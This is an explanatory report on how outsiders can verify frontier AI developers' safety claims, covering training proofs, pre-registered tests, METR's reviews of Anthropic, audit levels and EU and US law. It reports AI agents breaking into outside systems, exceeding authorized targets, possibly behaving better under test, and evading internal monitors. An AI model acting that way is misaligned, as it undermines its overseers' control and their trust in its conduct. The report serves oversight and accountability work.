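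For a model with 405 billion parameters, each saved copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so storing copies from the last 100 steps takes 81 terabytes, a small amount for a large data center. The largest overhead comes from making the chips give exactly the same result each time, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests with a much smaller model on eight H100s. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their whole method would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

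The new estimate is so much lower because the auditor checks only samples and because the estimate excludes the work of producing the proofs. Nobody has built the system. The researchers think a usable proof of concept would take about three years, and they list thirteen problems to solve first. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models like Maverick that use only some of their parameters for each token. A developer could also prove everything about one training run and not disclose another.

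### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof of which weights produced the answers would not have settled the argument over ARC-AGI-3, because the same weights scored both 70.3% and 100%. An evaluator also needs to know the model's full input, because a developer that could keep part of it secret could add instructions or hints and still produce a valid proof.

A proof also cannot establish that a test measures the right thing. Voters on LMArena choose the answer they like better, which is not always the more accurate one. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on one of the leaderboards for ARC-AGI-2, an older set of visual puzzles. Reflection's general-purpose Beam 1.0 scored 23.5% on ARC Prize's own leaderboard, though the two leaderboards may not use identical puzzles. Proofs could confirm both scores, but they would not show that the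 small model is more capable in general.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, or GPT-6 Astra may have recognized a scenario based on a well-known incident. Proof that GPT-6 Astra's weights produced the answers would not show which explanation is right, because both would lead to the same score.

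Proofs can help a little here. If the same commitment covers the test and everyday use, an evaluator who finds a difference in behavior can rule out a switch of models as the cause. But the evaluator still has to find the difference, for example by using test tasks taken from real use, which a model is less likely to identify as a test.

### Registering tests in advance

A developer can also mislead people with genuine results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of trials, and a safety test consists of 20 trials. The model has a 36% chance of completing the test without misbehaving. If the developer runs the test five times, it has an 89% chance of getting at least one run without misbehavior to publish, and it could attach a valid proof to every answer in that run.

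Choosing the highest-scoring of several models can also inflate the reported score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If 27 models were equally good and their scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

Leading medical journals have dealt with this problem since 2005 by requiring researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. An AI developer could similarly register a test with an outsider before running it. The entry would contain the commitment to the weights, a hash of the questions, the settings, the grading rules and the number of runs. The developer would then have to report every run, including any that crashed. If it had registered five runs and published four, readers would see that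 one was missing. If it had registered 27 models, they would know to discount the best score.

Registration does not prevent a developer from rehearsing a test in private, adjusting the model until it passes, and only then registering. Compute accounting would not help find these rehearsals, because they use so little computing. Answering 1,000 short questions with Maverick takes roughly 3.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a single H100 could do in about a minute and a half at 40% of its peak speed.

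An outside evaluator can make rehearsals much less useful by keeping the questions secret until the developer has registered the weights. The developer could still practice on similar questions, but it could not keep adjusting the model to the real ones. The evaluator would need new questions for the next test, because the old ones would have been on the developer's servers. Outsiders have no comparable protection when the developer writes the test and so has the questions from the start.

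## Audits and legal inspections of AI companies

A developer's case that its models are safe rests on more than test scores. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their developer did not intend. The argument's eight main claims cover topics such as what the models could do in secret, how they were trained and how likely Anthropic was to catch them misbehaving. Sensors and cryptographic proofs cannot check an argument like that. Someone has to read and judge the evidence, nearly all of which belongs to Anthropic.

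### METR's review

METR published its judgment on October 20. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, which contains material Anthropic left out of the public version. They call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

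The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had rated the risk as low, up from very low in February. The reviewers' best guess was that "low" was right for July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

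A conclusion that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited does not stay valid for long. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is fairly safe whatever its goals, but the next model may be able to cause one. Anthropic's report covered the period up to July 15, so the review was already three months out of date when it appeared.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents was weaker than the public evidence suggested. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), about half of the text the agents process reaches an automated monitor at some point, and a second stage picks out about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. The public report acknowledges that some agents go unmonitored and that the monitoring can be turned off in simple ways. Anthropic left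 out the details so that they would not end up in search engines or the training data of future models.

### What rested on Anthropic's word

Almost every fact in the review came from Anthropic. The reviewers could not check the coverage figures against the underlying logs or find out whether the internal report had left anything out. METR had some evidence of its own, because one of its staff had spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

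Even METR's knowledge of what the models can do comes partly from Anthropic. When METR (2026) assessed a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days.

Some of Anthropic's statements deserve more trust than others. A company has little reason to invent flaws in its own monitoring, so the reviewers could largely trust the withheld examples. But they could not tell whether Anthropic knew of worse flaws or had missed others.

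In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which the company discovered in August while assembling material that METR had requested. These transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, though it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

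Reviewers with more access have found more. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating research, using some non-public material. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests.

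Anthropic gave METR the private version of its August report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public learned of this difference because an outsider had read both versions.

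### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has since begun embedding outside evaluators. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff had received office space, company computers and broad access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk analysis but could still redact non-public information, as it did in METR's November assessment of research speed.

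Evaluators who can search a company's systems are harder to mislead than those who have to request files, as METR had to when it investigated OpenAI's agents. But if a dishonest company supplied the evaluators' computers, it could watch what they searched for and hide records they had not yet reached.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank has no such power over its supervisors. Gyges also argues that the social ties between METR's staff and AI companies, which METR acknowledges, would disqualify an accountant. However, METR assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so it avoided one conflict of interest that financial auditors have because their clients pay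 them.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this.

| Level | What the auditor can assess | Reliance on the company's honesty | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Heavy | Best existing practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
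| 2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Still less | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | The same, and whether the company has seriously deceived the auditor | The auditor can rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review would reach level 1 at best, because it relied on a single document from the company. METR's embedded evaluators are closer to level 2. At either level, a company determined to lie could probably succeed.

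An audit of one system can miss problems elsewhere in the company, even when nobody lies. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biological weapons filters on conversations with its contractors, which totaled 133 million. An auditor who tested only the public version of Claude would have found the filters working. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic's own report.

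Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to the insides of models, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff, with more access at higher levels. At level 4, an auditor would presumably need all of these. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the records were genuine and complete. That would require equipment like the network taps and sensors described in earlier sections, which engineers have not finished developing.

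Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. The conclusions of METR's October review would then expire with the release of a model whose capabilities were no longer so limited.

### How financial auditors check with the bank

Financial auditors face a similar problem, because their clients keep the books. To check how much money a company has, an auditor writes to the company's bank instead of relying on bank statements the company supplies. The bank replies directly to the auditor.

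Auditors can confirm a company's balance with its bank only if their request reaches the bank. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, rented a post office box and passed it off as the bank's address. When auditors and regulators wrote to confirm the balance, he received the letters and forged the answers. The fraud lasted nearly 20 years and cost customers more than $200 million. It collapsed in 2012, when regulators began getting balances from banks electronically. Wasendorf controlled the channel between the bank and the auditors, much as a host country might control the cable from a test-ban monitoring station.

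An auditor could confirm an AI company's chip purchases and rented computing. But nobody outside Anthropic can confirm how many agents evaded its monitor, because no outsider has a record of what those agents did.

An auditor could test claims like that by creating events whose details the auditor already knows. Suppose the auditor secretly has agents misbehave 50 times on the company's systems. If the monitor catches 30 of them, it probably catches about 60% of misbehavior of that kind. All 50 should also appear in the logs. If the logs were missing 5% of such events at random, the auditor would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of the 50 missing. This test would expose careless record-keeping, but not a company that left one secret project out of its logs.

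In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects financial audit firms and can bar them from auditing listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

### What European officials can demand

METR depends on developers' permission, but the European Commission has had legal power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can require a developer to hand over documents and other information. If these are not enough to assess compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model through an API or by other means, including access to the source code. It can appoint independent experts to help.

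The European Commission can fine a developer for breaking the rules, refusing access, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Testing the model gives officials evidence that the company did not write. If a developer says its model refuses to plan cyberattacks, officials can ask it to plan one. But a test in December can't show what the company's AI agents did in July, so officials still need the company's logs for that. The logging software's source code could show which events it was supposed to record, but not whether the company was running that version in July.

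The rules for general-purpose models also don't provide for surprise searches. In competition cases, the Commission can arrive unannounced, copy files and seal rooms overnight. In 2008 it fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million after inspectors found a broken seal on a room of documents. Under the new rules, an official checking an AI developer has to ask for records, which gives the company time to edit them.

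The first cases may come soon. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the break-ins by their agents and whether the incidents had affected organizations in the EU. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this as the law's first test. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

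Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the exemption covers them, the Commission would have little power over internal activity.

### American state laws

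California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws target the largest developers, but only the Illinois law requires an outside party to check the developers' claims.

| Law | What the state or public receives | Can an outsider test the records? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | Not routinely |
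| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Not routinely |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar disclosures, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | Yes, as far as the auditor's access allows |

In California and New York, the attorney general can investigate a suspected violation and demand documents, but the states' AI laws do not set up regular inspections. Officials usually have no independent evidence to check an incident report against. California's law applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and each developer calculates its own total.

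Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of AI companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who only compares a company's written policies with its written reports will learn little about whether either is accurate. The audit would be a much better check if the auditor also planted test events or confirmed the company's computing use with its cloud supplier.

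The state laws may not last in their present form. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law. Amodei replied that the company could have handled this better and that it had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

### What law adds to technology

Hashing and signing a record doesn't prove that it is true, but the law can penalize a company for falsifying it. California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they make them reasonably and in good faith. New York's attorney general can also sue over false statements. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so investors could sue it over misleading statements in that filing. Anyone who falsifies records to obstruct a federal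 investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years.

State fines are much smaller than European ones. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that in about ten minutes, and it could face a European fine of $1.5 billion. Under the rule Cankaya applies to covert cheating, a company that expected to gain more than the penalty would not be deterred even if it were certain to be caught, though a scandal could cost it far more than the fine.

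When a log is missing, an auditor who follows Zhao's method has to call the claim undecidable, so a dishonest company may prefer losing a log to producing it. A record-keeping law can remove that advantage by making the loss itself a violation. American courts can also tell a jury to assume that electronic records a company destroyed on purpose would have hurt its case. California has a narrower rule that requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check what was removed.

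Employees may be the best source of evidence about work that was never logged, because the engineers on a secret training run know about it. Suppose 50 people know, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If only five people know, the chance is about 10%.

Protection against retaliation should make people more willing to report. SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A data center technician who noticed an undeclared run would have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of AI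 Act violations and protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff.

The number of potential witnesses may be shrinking. According to a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reproduces, Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. If a company gave most of a secret project to AI agents, fewer people would be able to reveal it.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies object that audits would expose their trade secrets. Anthropic said it had redacted information "that could accelerate other AI developers" from METR's November assessment. That worry is reasonable for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. An auditor can publish only a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in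 some cases, to a regulator.

Security is a harder problem, because every auditor with access to a developer's systems is another person a spy could bribe or hack. Publishing a list of monitoring weaknesses would inform readers, but it would also help a misbehaving model. A company can limit these risks by showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors in its own offices, and confidential evaluations can keep model weights from auditors altogether. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI systems summarize material that is too sensitive to share. But if the developer's own model wrote the summaries, auditors would be relying on another tool the developer supplied.

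Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to audits for the largest developers. A team of 20 auditors at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 0.02% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for New York's duties, the same team would cost 2% of revenue.

Qualified auditors may be harder to find than the money to pay them. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff to check even Anthropic, and Illinois will require annual audits of every large developer from 2028. Many of the people who understand these systems best work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period when people move between AI companies and auditors, which would make auditors more independent but leave them fewer people to hire.
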